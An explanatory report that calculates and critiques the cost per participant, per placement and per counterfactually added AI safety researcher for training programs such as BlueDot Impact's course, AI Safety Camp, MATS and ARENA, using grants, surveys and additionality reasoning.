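# What it costs for training programs to produce a new AI safety researcher

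## How a cost per new researcher is calculated

AI safety is technical research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Nonprofit training programs are one of the main ways into the field, and the foundations that fund them want to know what each new researcher costs. Published estimates range from a few thousand dollars to well over $100,000, largely because they divide different costs by different outcomes.

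The programs differ most in how much of a person's time they take. Introductory courses need a few hours a week. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes a 2023 round that combined eight weeks of reading and online discussion with a four-week project, at about four hours a week. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, according to its current course page, *Technical AI Safety*. Skills bootcamps are shorter and more intense. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering in person in London for four to five weeks. AI Safety Camp puts volunteers into part-time project teams, each with a mentor. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open* lists a workload of one hour on a normal workday and seven hours on a weekend "sprint day", from January to May.

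Full-time mentored fellowships cost the most per person. LASR Labs in London pays participants £11,000 for 13 weeks and covers food, office space and travel. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows ten weeks of research under mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. The fellowship included a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for compute (rented computer time for experiments), and housing, meals and travel. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of existing knowledge about hiring in the field, estimates the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500 and finds that many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

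Philanthropy pays for most of this, and Coefficient Giving gives far more than any other funder. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. An updated version of the bulletin's table from Manifund, a grantmaking platform, lists $409 million in donations from Coefficient Giving to AI safety of all kinds in 2025, and $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder. Ryan Kidd of MATS describes his program as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", and Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, recommended £300,000 for BlueDot Impact's general support.

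### Three costs and one formula

People quote three different figures as "the cost of a researcher".

- **Cost per participant** is a program's spending divided by the number of people who took part.
- **Cost per placement** is the same spending divided by the number of participants later found working in AI safety, whatever the reason they are there.
- **Cost per added researcher** is the same spending divided by the number who work in AI safety and would not have done so without the program.

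Only the last of these shows what the program changed. It depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the program had not existed or had not admitted the person. Governments face the same problem when they pay for housing or job schemes, and British officials call it additionality. HCA's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a manual for housing and regeneration projects, repeats the Treasury's test that an impact is additional if it would not have occurred without the intervention.

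One formula connects the three:

cost per added researcher = cost per participant ÷ (*P* × *A*)

*P* is the share of participants who later work in the field, and *A* is the share of those who would not have entered it without the program. Dividing the cost per participant by *P* gives the cost per placement, and dividing again by *A* gives the cost per added researcher. Since *A* cannot exceed 1, an added researcher costs at least as much as a placement. An added researcher costs twice as much as a placement if half of the people placed would have entered the field anyway, and ten times as much if nine in ten would have.

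An evaluator can estimate *P* by looking people up on LinkedIn. Nobody can observe *A*, and the result is most sensitive to it when it is small. Lowering *A* from 90% to 85% raises the final cost by about 6%, while lowering it from 10% to 5% doubles the cost. Some estimates merge the two shares into one. For example, Holton and Yagudin, who assessed AI Safety Camp for the consultancy Arb Research, divide the camp's budget by the number of participants times a single conversion rate.

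*P* also depends on how "in the field" is defined. A count of everyone with a job related to AI safety will be higher than a count of people who have published research on it. The date of the count also matters, because some people take years to find a job and others leave.

### What goes into the cost

Development economists have argued over the numerator, the program's cost, for much longer than AI safety funders have. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research nonprofit, opens *The Decisions Behind the Numbers* with two analyses of similar programs, one putting the cost at $400 per outcome and the other at $1,200. IPA explains that in many such cases the programs are alike and the accounting differs. To decide what counts as a cost, IPA asks what somebody would have to spend to replicate the program tomorrow.

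The obvious costs of a training program are stipends, housing, travel, office space, compute and staff. Leaving out even one of these can change an estimate substantially. At the rates MATS advertised for autumn 2026, ten weeks of compute budget comes to about $18,400, compared with about $11,500 for ten weeks of stipend. The cost of selecting participants is easier to overlook. J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, includes finding and identifying participants among the costs of any program. A fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants has to assess more than thirty applications for every place it fills.

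Other costs don't appear in the program's accounts, such as the time that mentors often give without charging for it. J-PAL multiplies volunteers' hours by the wage they could earn elsewhere, because another program, or the same one at a larger scale, may not find people willing to work for nothing. That reasoning applies well to mentors, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies senior researchers who can supervise juniors as one of the field's shortages. An hour they spend mentoring may well be an hour they would otherwise have spent on research.

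Participants also give up time and often salary. J-PAL would count this when estimating what a program costs society, but would allow an analyst to leave it out when estimating what the implementing organisation spent. A foundation will mostly care about its own money, so it will see the stipend as the cost. For society, the stipend is a transfer from one party to another and the cost is the work the fellow would otherwise have done, so adding the full stipend to the full forgone salary counts the same weeks twice.

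A single program's cost per researcher also leaves out what other programs spent on the same person. ARENA advertises that its alumni have gone on to MATS and LASR Labs. Someone who takes an introductory course, a bootcamp and a fellowship before getting a job can be counted as a placement by all three programs, each of which includes only its own budget. The total cost of training that researcher is the sum of what the three programs spent on them.

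### Average and marginal cost

Average cost is total spending divided by the number of participants. Marginal cost is the extra spending needed to add one more. The two differ because some costs are fixed, such as renting a headquarters or writing a curriculum, while others grow with every person admitted. A foundation needs the average cost to decide whether a program should exist, and the marginal cost to decide whether to pay for twenty more places in a program that will run anyway.

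The marginal cost of a place in a training program can be close to the average cost. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned cost models of several programs, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* splits four budgets into fixed and variable costs. Fixed costs were $1.36 million of a $9 million budget for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program for high school students, and $68,000 of $350,000 for a student group at a top university. An undergraduate summer course and a research stipend program had almost no fixed costs. Dividing variable costs by the total budget (a step the models do not take) gives a marginal cost per place of 81% of the average for the student group, 85% for Atlas, and at least 96% for the other two.

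Those models assume that variable costs rise smoothly with the number of participants, but real costs tend to rise in steps. In a discussion course, adding a student to a group with an empty seat costs almost nothing, while adding one who makes a new group necessary means paying another facilitator. In early 2022, Cambridge EA, which ran the course that BlueDot Impact later took over, was offering facilitators £800 each.

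Even when an extra place is cheap, the marginal cost of an added researcher could be above or below the average. The program ranked the next person it admits below everyone it had already accepted, which probably lowers *P*. The effect on *A* is harder to guess, since a weaker applicant may have had fewer other ways into the field.

### A real case: BlueDot Impact's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's 2022 course on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) is a good worked example because BlueDot published most of the inputs. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, its May 2024 post, reports 450 applications, 342 offers of a place, and a cost of roughly £440 per student. From the application forms, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It later searched participants' LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs, surveyed alumni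 in January 2024, and concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full-time. The post gives this as 37% of the cohort, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

The post does not give a cost per placement, but its figures are enough to calculate one. Multiplying £440 by 342 gives total spending of £150,480. Dividing that total by the number of people in successively narrower groups gives the following costs per person.

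| People counted | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered a place | 342 | £440 |
| Those working in AI safety by 2024 | 123 | £1,223 |
| The same, minus the 18 already there at the start | 105 | £1,433 |
| Those who, by BlueDot Impact's estimate, would not otherwise be in the field | 20 | £7,524 |

Every row uses the full £150,480 as the numerator. The course could not know in advance who would end up in the field, so the cost of producing the 123 who did includes the money spent on the 219 who did not. Subtracting the 18 also assumes that all of them were still in AI safety two years later, which the post does not establish.

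The cost after subtraction, £1,433, looks extremely low. It leaves out people who were already in the field in January 2022, but still counts people who might have joined without the course. BlueDot Impact found that 85 of the 105 had written on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety, and had tentative plans for doing so. It describes the course's effect on them as acceleration, meaning that they found good roles sooner and did better in them. That may be valuable, but it is different from conversion, which means bringing in someone who would not otherwise have joined.

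The remaining 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, so they are the people BlueDot Impact may have converted. The last row of the table counts only them. In the formula, *P* is 123/342, or 36%, and *A* is 20/123, or 16%. Dividing £440 by *P* × *A* gives £7,524, about $10,000 at early 2022 exchange rates. That is more than five times the figure after subtraction and seventeen times the cost per student.

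Even this number is less certain than it looks. The body of the post credits the course with "most of the 20", and only the conclusion counts all 20. If "most" meant 11, the smallest majority, each would have cost £13,680. Sorting people by what they wrote on a form can also cause errors in both directions. Some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans without the course, and some of the 20 might have entered the field another way. BlueDot Impact had no comparison group of similar people who did not take the course, so its estimate of *A* is its own judgment of a course it ran.

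The denominator is also a problem, because the 342 people it counts are those who received offers, and the organisers admit that in 2022 they did not reliably know who came to the sessions. J-PAL warns against combining a cost per participant with a result that covers everyone offered a place. If the £440 is a cost per participant, and a quarter of those offered a place did not take part, then total spending was nearer £113,000 and the other costs in the table fall by a quarter.

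The £440 could, however, understate the cost. The post gives no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the figure includes salaries for the two people who spent two weeks assessing applications and the one person who spent a further three months on logistics. It almost certainly excludes the students' own time. If the 2022 course took as many hours as the 2023 round, each student who finished put in about 48 hours, worth £720 at an illustrative £15 an hour, which is well above the £440. Any later bootcamp or fellowship would add to the cost.

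These qualifications get lost when other sources repeat a number. EA Crux Project's wiki page *Field Building Analysis* tabulates the cost of moving one person into an AI safety career through a training program, and lists "$440-2,000" for BlueDot Impact. The lower number matches the price of one place on the 2022 course, converted from pounds to dollars.

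## AI Safety Camp: the estimate of $12,000 to $30,000

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, an outside evaluation, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimate that the camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per added researcher. They tried to count only people who would not have joined the field without the camp, so their estimate should be compared with the £7,524 figure for BlueDot Impact's course, not the £440 figure.

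The camp is cheap because it is online and has very few staff. Its part-time teams spend about a hundred hours on a project, according to *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a 2022 evaluation that drew on interviews with participants and mentors. Since the eighth camp, in 2023, people with a project idea have applied to lead a team, so the organisers don't have to compete with other programs for well-known mentors. *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' December 2023 appeal, reports 251 participants in 74 teams over the first eight camps.

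By then the camp was out of money. Some of its grants had come from the crypto exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed the camp froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back. Three staff went without a year's salary, and Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen ran the ninth camp as volunteers. They also commissioned Arb's assessment, paying $10,000 from separate funding. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024), an appeal for donations published the day after the assessment, quoted the $12,000 to $30,000 as a preliminary result.

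Arb disclosed other conflicts of interest. Its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp. Sam Holton, who led the work, had no connection with the camp, but Arb invited both directors and both organisers to comment before publication. Ellen thought this was "enough to take the report with a grain of salt" and encouraged people to look for flaws in the analysis.

### How many participants became researchers

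Holton and Yagudin surveyed alumni of every camp and got 24 replies, from about a tenth of all participants. Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, they also looked up 101 participants of camps 4, 5 and 6, which ran online between 2020 and 2022, and compared what each had published before and after the camp.

Of the 101 people, 21 (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published at least one thing afterwards, not counting papers from the camp project itself. This percentage is a conversion rate only if none of the 21 would have published without the camp. Holton and Yagudin then excluded everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

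The survey produced two more rates. Four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight said it had slightly helped them along a path they were already on. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of the rates and settled on a range of 5–10%, with a 70% probability that the true rate falls within it.

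Removing people with research experience is a crude way to find out who needed the camp. It excludes clear conversions, such as a machine-learning researcher who had never thought of working on safety and switched because of the camp. It also keeps newcomers who would have entered the field another way, and there may be many of them, since the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety. Timing also matters, because Camp 6 ended in June 2022, which gave its participants about a year and a half to publish before Arb reported.

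Both rates are also based on small numbers of people. Holton and Yagudin give no margin of error, but a standard 95% confidence interval around 8 out of 101 runs from about 4% to 15%. The survey rate is based on four people, or perhaps five, because the assessment later mentions five respondents who called the camp pivotal. One of them is Leech, Arb's own co-founder. Without him, the survey rate would drop from 4 out of 249 to 3 out of 249, or 1.2%.

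The tracking data can also be split into the two shares used earlier, though the assessment does not do this. Of the 101 participants, 48 had some publication on AI or AI safety, so *P* is 48%. The eight conversions were among those 48, which makes *A* 17%, almost the same as the 16% for BlueDot Impact's course. The similarity means little, because BlueDot Impact counted jobs and Arb counted publications.

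### From a conversion rate to a cost

Holton and Yagudin took their costs from the organisers' proposals for future camps, which ranged from about $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The lower budget covered two organisers for four months at $7,000 a month each, plus $2,000 of software. The higher one ($313,000 before rounding) covered three organisers for six months and added $185,000 in participant stipends. Assuming 100 participants a year, Holton and Yagudin divided each budget by the number of researchers it would produce at rates of 5% and 10%. The table shows their four results, along with figures calculated the same way for the other rates from the assessment.

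| Conversion rate | Where it comes from | Cost on a $60,000 budget | Cost on a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Survey, 4 of 249 | $37,400 | $186,800 |
| 5% | Low end of Holton's range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | Tracking, 8 of 101 | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| 10% | High end of Holton's range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% | Tracking, 21 of 101 | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Holton and Yagudin label $6,000 optimistic and $60,000 pessimistic, and their summary gives only the two results in between. That range is misleading because its ends assume both different budgets and different conversion rates. The $12,000 figure combines the small budget with the low rate, and the $30,000 figure combines the large budget with the high rate. At Holton's rates, a donor should expect to pay $6,000 to $12,000 per added researcher with the small budget and $30,000 to $60,000 with the large one. Most of the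 extra money would go on stipends. If stipends make people more likely to stay in the field, the larger camp might cost less per added researcher than this, but Arb had no data on whether they do.

The organisers had also planned the larger budget for more than 100 people, with stipends for 40 research leads and 120 team members. Holton and Yagudin leave out the leads when they count participants. Doing the same here gives a cost of $2,608 per team member and $26,000 to $52,000 per added researcher.

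None of this is money the camp had spent, and the spending recorded in AI Safety Camp's own statistics is far lower. Camps 4, 5 and 6 together spent $24,366, or about $3,000 for each of the eight people Arb counted as converted. However, those records appear to leave out organisers' pay. Adding salaries of $56,000 per camp, as in the small budget, would bring the total to about $192,000, or $24,000 per conversion. That is within the published range, but for a different reason. The three camps had only 91 participants in total, by the camp's count, so the organisers' pay is divided among few conversions.

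It is doubtful that a conversion rate from those camps applies to later ones. Camp 6, which supplied half of the 91, accepted 49 of 229 applicants. Camp 9 accepted 156 of 240 for its teams, and AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* describes it as the largest camp so far, with the smallest staff. Oliver Habryka assessed the eighth camp for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to individual AI safety researchers, and recommended against funding it. In a comment reposted under Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal, he wrote that the research leads were much weaker than in past years, so he was unwilling to extrapolate from earlier camps the way Arb had.

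Habryka was judging project plans, and nobody had yet followed up the people who joined those projects. Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked briefly at the ninth camp's projects and thought they were no worse than those of his own year. He is hardly neutral, because he credits the camp with getting him into the field and gave it €5,000, and Arb singled him out as the most impactful of the respondents who called the camp pivotal.

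### Comparison with grants to individuals

Holton and Yagudin had no comparable estimate for MATS, so they compared the camp with grants from the LTFF. They calculated from the fund's database that grants averaged $53,000 a year for people who were "upskilling", or studying to become researchers, and $80,000 a year for people already doing research. They argued that even if every upskilling grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have become one, the camp would cost about the same or less per researcher.

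That assumption is generous to the grants, but the use of annual rates works against them, since someone who studies for six months at $53,000 a year costs the fund only $26,500. The conclusion also depends on the size of the camp. With 100 participants and a $300,000 budget, the camp has to convert at least 5.7% of them to get below $53,000 per researcher. On $60,000 it needs to convert only 1.1%. (Neither threshold is in the assessment.)

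Holton and Yagudin then offer a funder two options: pay an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year, or create a new one for about $40,000. They do not explain the $40,000, which is above their published range. In a comment under their assessment, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to the comparison. He called it a "false equivalence" if you can't have one without the other, because the researcher who receives the $80,000 first has to learn the work somewhere. Kidd believes training and mentorship are scarcer than money. He wrote that MATS's budget would achieve substantially less if all of it went to the LTFF to support independent researchers.

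Holton largely agreed. He saw MATS as a next step after the camp for many people, so the two programs complement each other and their costs per researcher can't be cleanly compared. He hoped to model how a funder should divide money between them. One of the camp's organisers rejected the idea that the programs are steps, because participants arrive at every stage of their careers and some who have led a project come back to join somebody else's.

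Kidd's objection doesn't change the estimate of the camp's cost, but it changes how a funder can use it. Producing a researcher is a one-off expense, but employing one costs money every year. A funder who spends $30,000 to bring someone into the field and then supports them at $80,000 a year for five years has spent $430,000, of which the camp accounts for 7%. Holton and Yagudin point out that the later research costs the funder nothing if a university, government or company pays the salary. If the same funder pays, the benefit depends on how the newcomer's work compares with the weakest project that would otherwise have received the money.

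### Counting research years instead of researchers

Thomas Kwa, another critic in the discussion of the camp's appeal, argued that the number of researchers is the wrong measure because some people's research is worth vastly more than others'. He preferred to add up the value of the research that alumni go on to produce. The Center for AI Safety had tried something similar in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which measures programs in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

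One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field. The scientist is at peak productivity and works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than this. An hour from a professor counts ten times as much as an hour from a research scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student a tenth as much. For each participant, the model calculates:

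QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) d*t*

Scientist-equivalence is the weight for the type of job, and *t* is the number of years since the program began. The model subtracts what the same person would have produced without the program. In the Center's example, a $200,000 program has ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Without the program, they would all have worked on irrelevant topics. Before any discounting, each is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

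The Center discounts future work by 20% a year. It reasons that new research topics tend to grow exponentially, so early work has an outsized effect. If work on a topic had begun a year earlier, the topic might have 20% more researchers today. The Center acknowledges that others would prefer later research, when there are more advanced models to study. With the discount, a year of work counts as 1 year if done now, 0.8 if done next year and 0.64 the year after, so even an endless career would count as only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years.

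In the comments on his assessment, Holton tried converting the camp's results into QARYs. He assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do ten years of discounted, quality-adjusted work, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. He thought this was similar to the Center's result for its undergraduate summer course, but the published result for that course is 19. The Center's result for undergraduate research stipends, 340, is the similar one.

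A commenter replied that 333 QARYs per $1 million was far too high, because it assumed ten discounted years of research when even an infinite career is worth only five, and because some of the camp's alumni become engineers. Holton recalculated using about 4.5 discounted years, the value of ten consecutive years at a 20% discount. After glancing at the jobs alumni had taken, he guessed that half would become scientists, and he counted the rest as zero. This gave 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before the research begins would halve the figure again.

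The table sets this beside the Center's results, with the cost of one QARY worked out from each.

| Program | QARYs per $1 million | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | 340 | $2,900 |
| Paying a research scientist for one year | 170 | $5,900 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 | $7,100 |
| AI Safety Camp (Holton's revised figure) | 75 | $13,300 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | 35 | $28,600 |
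| Undergraduate summer course | 19 | $52,600 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | $213,000 |

The camp's place in the middle means little, because Holton applied only some of the Center's adjustments and left ability and relevance at 1. In the Center's model, those two adjustments raised undergraduate stipends from 2,600 to 18,000 QARYs per $1 million, before lower productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount brought the result down to 340. The Center warns that two plausible views about which topics matter could change a program's result a thousandfold. The rows for paying researchers directly are also for someone with ten times the average ability. Even within Holton's method, a cost of $12,000 per researcher gives about 186 QARYs per $1 million, while $60,000 gives about 37.

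### What the camp costs now

Linsefors said in January 2024 that she had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much it had contributed to their success, and that a second report would include their answers. Arb does not appear to have published that report. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists the papers and other outputs of the tenth camp, but does not estimate how many of its participants would have entered the field anyway.

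The camp has run on budgets much closer to $60,000 than to $300,000. The organisers raised $103,000 for the tenth camp, held from January to April 2025, according to Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, gave $30,000 of this, and donors on Manifund gave nearly all the rest. The camp had 156 team members, so the organisers raised $660 per member. When they invited people to lead projects at the 2026 camp, they had no money for stipends and planned to offer them only in low-income countries, if they received a grant.

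In early 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* requested up to $126,000 for the next camp's basic costs, including salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute. An additional $54,000 would let the organisers plan further ahead and look for another colleague. If the twelfth camp has as many team members as the tenth, the basic budget comes to $808 per member. An added researcher would then cost between $8,100 and $16,200 at Holton's conversion rate of 5–10%, or about $50,000 at the survey's 1.6%.

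## MATS and ARENA: cost per place and per alumnus in the field

Neither MATS nor ARENA has published a cost per researcher, so the unit costs below are our own calculations from grants, price quotes and alumni reports. They are costs per placement, so they can't be compared directly with Arb's $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher at AI Safety Camp.

MATS runs its ten-week fellowships mostly in Berkeley. Mentors pick their own scholars, and in Winter 2023–24 their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The program began in the winter of 2021–22 and was known as SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*, the record of a November 2022 grant from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, describes a collaboration between the Stanford group and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative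 (BERI), a nonprofit that supports such projects. BERI was MATS's fiscal sponsor until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, and MATS has been an independent charity since then.

### What a place at MATS costs

In 2024 Kidd told donors that MATS could take more scholars the following summer at a marginal cost of $35,000 each. For the 2026 programs, Kidd quoted a marginal cost of $40,800 per fellow, 17% more. Donors on Manifund had already paid for about 11 extra places.

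Neither figure comes with a breakdown, and the newer one looks low compared with what MATS now offers. At the autumn 2026 rates, ten weeks of stipend and compute total about $29,900, which leaves less than $11,000 of that figure for housing, meals, travel, office space and staff. Kidd gave his figure before MATS announced those rates, so it may be out of date. Fellows may also spend less than their full compute budget, and companies donate some of what fellows use. MATS values the ChatGPT and Codex access it got from OpenAI in March 2026 at $120,000.

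The average cost per scholar has to be calculated from grants, some of which are easy to miss. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists $2,641,368 for MATS, awarded to BERI shortly before the Winter 2023–24 program. That program had 63 scholars, so the grant comes to $41,900 per scholar. A separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, paid the stipends. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* lists another $732,631 for the same winter, or $11,600 per scholar, close to the $12,000 that a scholar would earn in ten 40-hour weeks at that winter's stipend of $30 an hour. Together, the two grants average $53,600 per scholar.

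Even this is approximate. The record of the BERI grant doesn't specify a cohort, and BERI passed $1.5 million on to MATS in the first half of 2024, so part of the grant may have paid for the summer program. But the winter program also had other funders, including donors on Manifund. Scholars who continued into an optional extension after the ten weeks cost more. That winter, 42 scholars applied to the LTFF for money to do so, and 30 got it.

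MATS has some control over the cost of a place. Before that winter, it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour because many alumni said they would have come for less. It estimated that the cut made room for about 18 more scholars, but this is true only if stipends are the only cost counted. Saving $4,000 on each of 63 scholars frees $252,000, which covers about 20 more stipends but only seven full places at $35,000 each.

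The table shows each cohort's total grants from the two funding streams. Its sources are the records above, Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, and shorter notices from Open Philanthropy.

| Cohort | To BERI or MATS | To AI Safety Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (Winter 2022–23) | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | $3,585,268 |
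| Fourth (Summer 2023) | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | $1,669,782 |
| Fifth (Winter 2023–24) | $2,641,368 | $732,631 | $3,373,999 |
| Sixth and seventh (Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25) | $3,382,029 | $2,381,609 | $5,763,638 |

The totals vary too much for any one to be a reliable price. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support nearly as much as for the third but gave BERI only about a fifth as much, possibly because BERI had money left over. The May 2024 grants to AI Safety Support in the last row name no cohort and are matched to these two only by date. That row also leaves out another $2,321,550 from Open Philanthropy for research projects in Winter 2024–25. Even if that cohort had 100 scholars, the size Kidd gave later, the research money alone came to about $23,200 each.

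MATS's own accounts don't settle its costs. Its 2024 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes nonprofits' filings, shows $2.9 million in spending but no grants to individuals, so the stipends appear to have remained in AI Safety Support's accounts. Donations are an even worse guide to costs, because MATS took in $6.3 million that year and spent less than half of it.

In 2025 MATS listed $20.9 million in cash donations, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. That would be $104,000 for each of 200 fellows, but much of the money was probably for later programs. The largest payment, $11.8 million in July, is half of a $23.6 million grant that Open Philanthropy reportedly made in May 2025, which suggests the funder was paying in instalments.

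### How many MATS alumni are in the field

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs and got 72 replies. The response rate was 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent research.

It is debatable whether the independent researchers count as placements, because some people choose to work that way and others do it while they look for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to live on. Some answers in the other categories are also hard to classify. One person's current work was a project at AI Safety Camp. Another chose "capabilities", meaning work on making AI more powerful, but described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

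The table shows how much these choices matter. One cost column uses Kidd's marginal cost from 2024, and the other uses the average from the Winter 2023–24 grants.

| Alumni counted as placed | Share | At $35,000 a place | At $53,600 a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in alignment work, if non-respondents did as well as respondents | 78% | $45,000 | $69,000 |
| Employed or interning only, same assumption | 49% | $72,000 | $110,000 |
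| All in alignment work, if no non-respondent is in the field | 36% | $98,000 | $150,000 |
| Employed or interning only, if no non-respondent is in the field | 22% | $157,000 | $240,000 |

The last two rows are too pessimistic, since some of the 85 people who didn't reply surely work in AI safety. The first two are probably too optimistic, because people whose careers are going well have more reason to reply. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which also covers later cohorts, warns of a "strong opt-in bias" in MATS's alumni data. MATS could easily narrow the range by looking up the 85 on LinkedIn, as BlueDot Impact did with its students.

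Both cost columns also use prices from later programs, because the people surveyed trained between 2021 and 2023. Grants give a rough check on them. The third and fourth cohorts received $5.26 million, which is about $33,500 per person when spread over all 157 alumni. This is probably low, because it leaves out the cost of the first two cohorts. It implies a cost per placement of $43,000 or more, even if non-respondents found placements at the same rate as respondents.

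Kidd gives a slightly higher figure in his later appeal for the 2026 programs, where he writes that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. At $40,800 a place, that would mean $51,000 per placement. He doesn't say how many alumni MATS traced or whether the 80% includes independent researchers. The share seems to depend on what counts as working on AI safety. In a follow-up of the spring 2024 extension, about five months after the program, MATS found that 61% of the 36 extension scholars were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. MATS had selected those scholars from the wider cohort, so they were likely to do better than average.

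### Acceleration and mentors

Kidd argues that MATS mainly speeds up people who were already heading for the field and helps scarce mentors take on more of them, so counting alumni in the field leaves out much of the program's value.

The survey has some evidence that MATS sped up publication. Among respondents, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Most (78%) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak answer and the summary doesn't separate it from "probably".

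If MATS gets each placed alumnus into the field six months early and changes nothing else, an extra year of research costs $90,000 at $45,000 per placement, excluding the researcher's salary. If the gain is two years, each extra year costs $22,500. The LTFF's grants to researchers averaged $80,000 a year including salary, so a few months of acceleration is an expensive way to fund research unless the training also makes the research better. Only 8% of respondents said that MATS had made their publication "much higher" in quality, though a publication written during a ten-week program may be a poor measure of what someone learned there.

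Average costs based on placements also count each founder as one person and leave out everyone they hire. Kidd says that 10% of alumni from before 2025 founded an AI safety organisation or team. One survey respondent wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Another, who founded the research group Timaeus, thought that a similar agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

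The argument about mentors is harder to assess, because MATS both takes and saves their time. Kidd says that MATS handles logistics, advertising, selection and research management, "greatly reducing the barriers to research mentorship". That may well persuade some researchers to mentor who otherwise wouldn't. But in Winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that time spent on an additional scholar would be taken from their own projects. Research managers, the MATS staff who help keep projects on track, saved mentors a little time. The median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of them but put the gain at only four productive hours. Far fewer mentors than expected found that the program had advanced their own research agenda. Neither the $35,000 nor the $53,600 figure includes the value of any research that mentors gave up.

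### ARENA

ARENA is much cheaper than MATS because it is shorter and pays no stipends, though it does pay for travel and accommodation. Participants work in an office shared with AI safety organisations. They do programming exercises in pairs and finish with a week-long project. They can skip the first week, which covers the basics of neural networks.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2024* records a grant of £245,895 (about $318,000) made in July 2024. ARENA 4.0 began that September with 33 participants. If the grant paid only for that program, each place cost about £7,450 ($9,600). A reader of ARENA's report also linked the grant to ARENA 4.0, and the dates fit, but the grant page doesn't specify which program the money was for.

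Four of the 33 had full-time AI safety jobs by the end of the course, a cost of £61,500 per placement. This count came too early to be a useful measure of placements, because ARENA surveyed people on the last day, when another 24 were applying for AI safety jobs or planning to. If half of those 24 eventually got one, the cost per placement would be £15,400, and if all of them did, it would be £8,800.

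The count may also credit ARENA with jobs that people already had. The 4.0 report doesn't say when the four got their offers, but some later reports do.

| Program | Participants | Jobs or confirmed offers at the end | Still applying or planning to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (September–October 2024) | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | 28 | 8, most of them held beforehand | 19 |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | 27 | 4 | 23 |
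| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 29 | None reported; 4 people in hiring processes | 24 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 6, all of them held beforehand; 6 more people in hiring processes | 13 |

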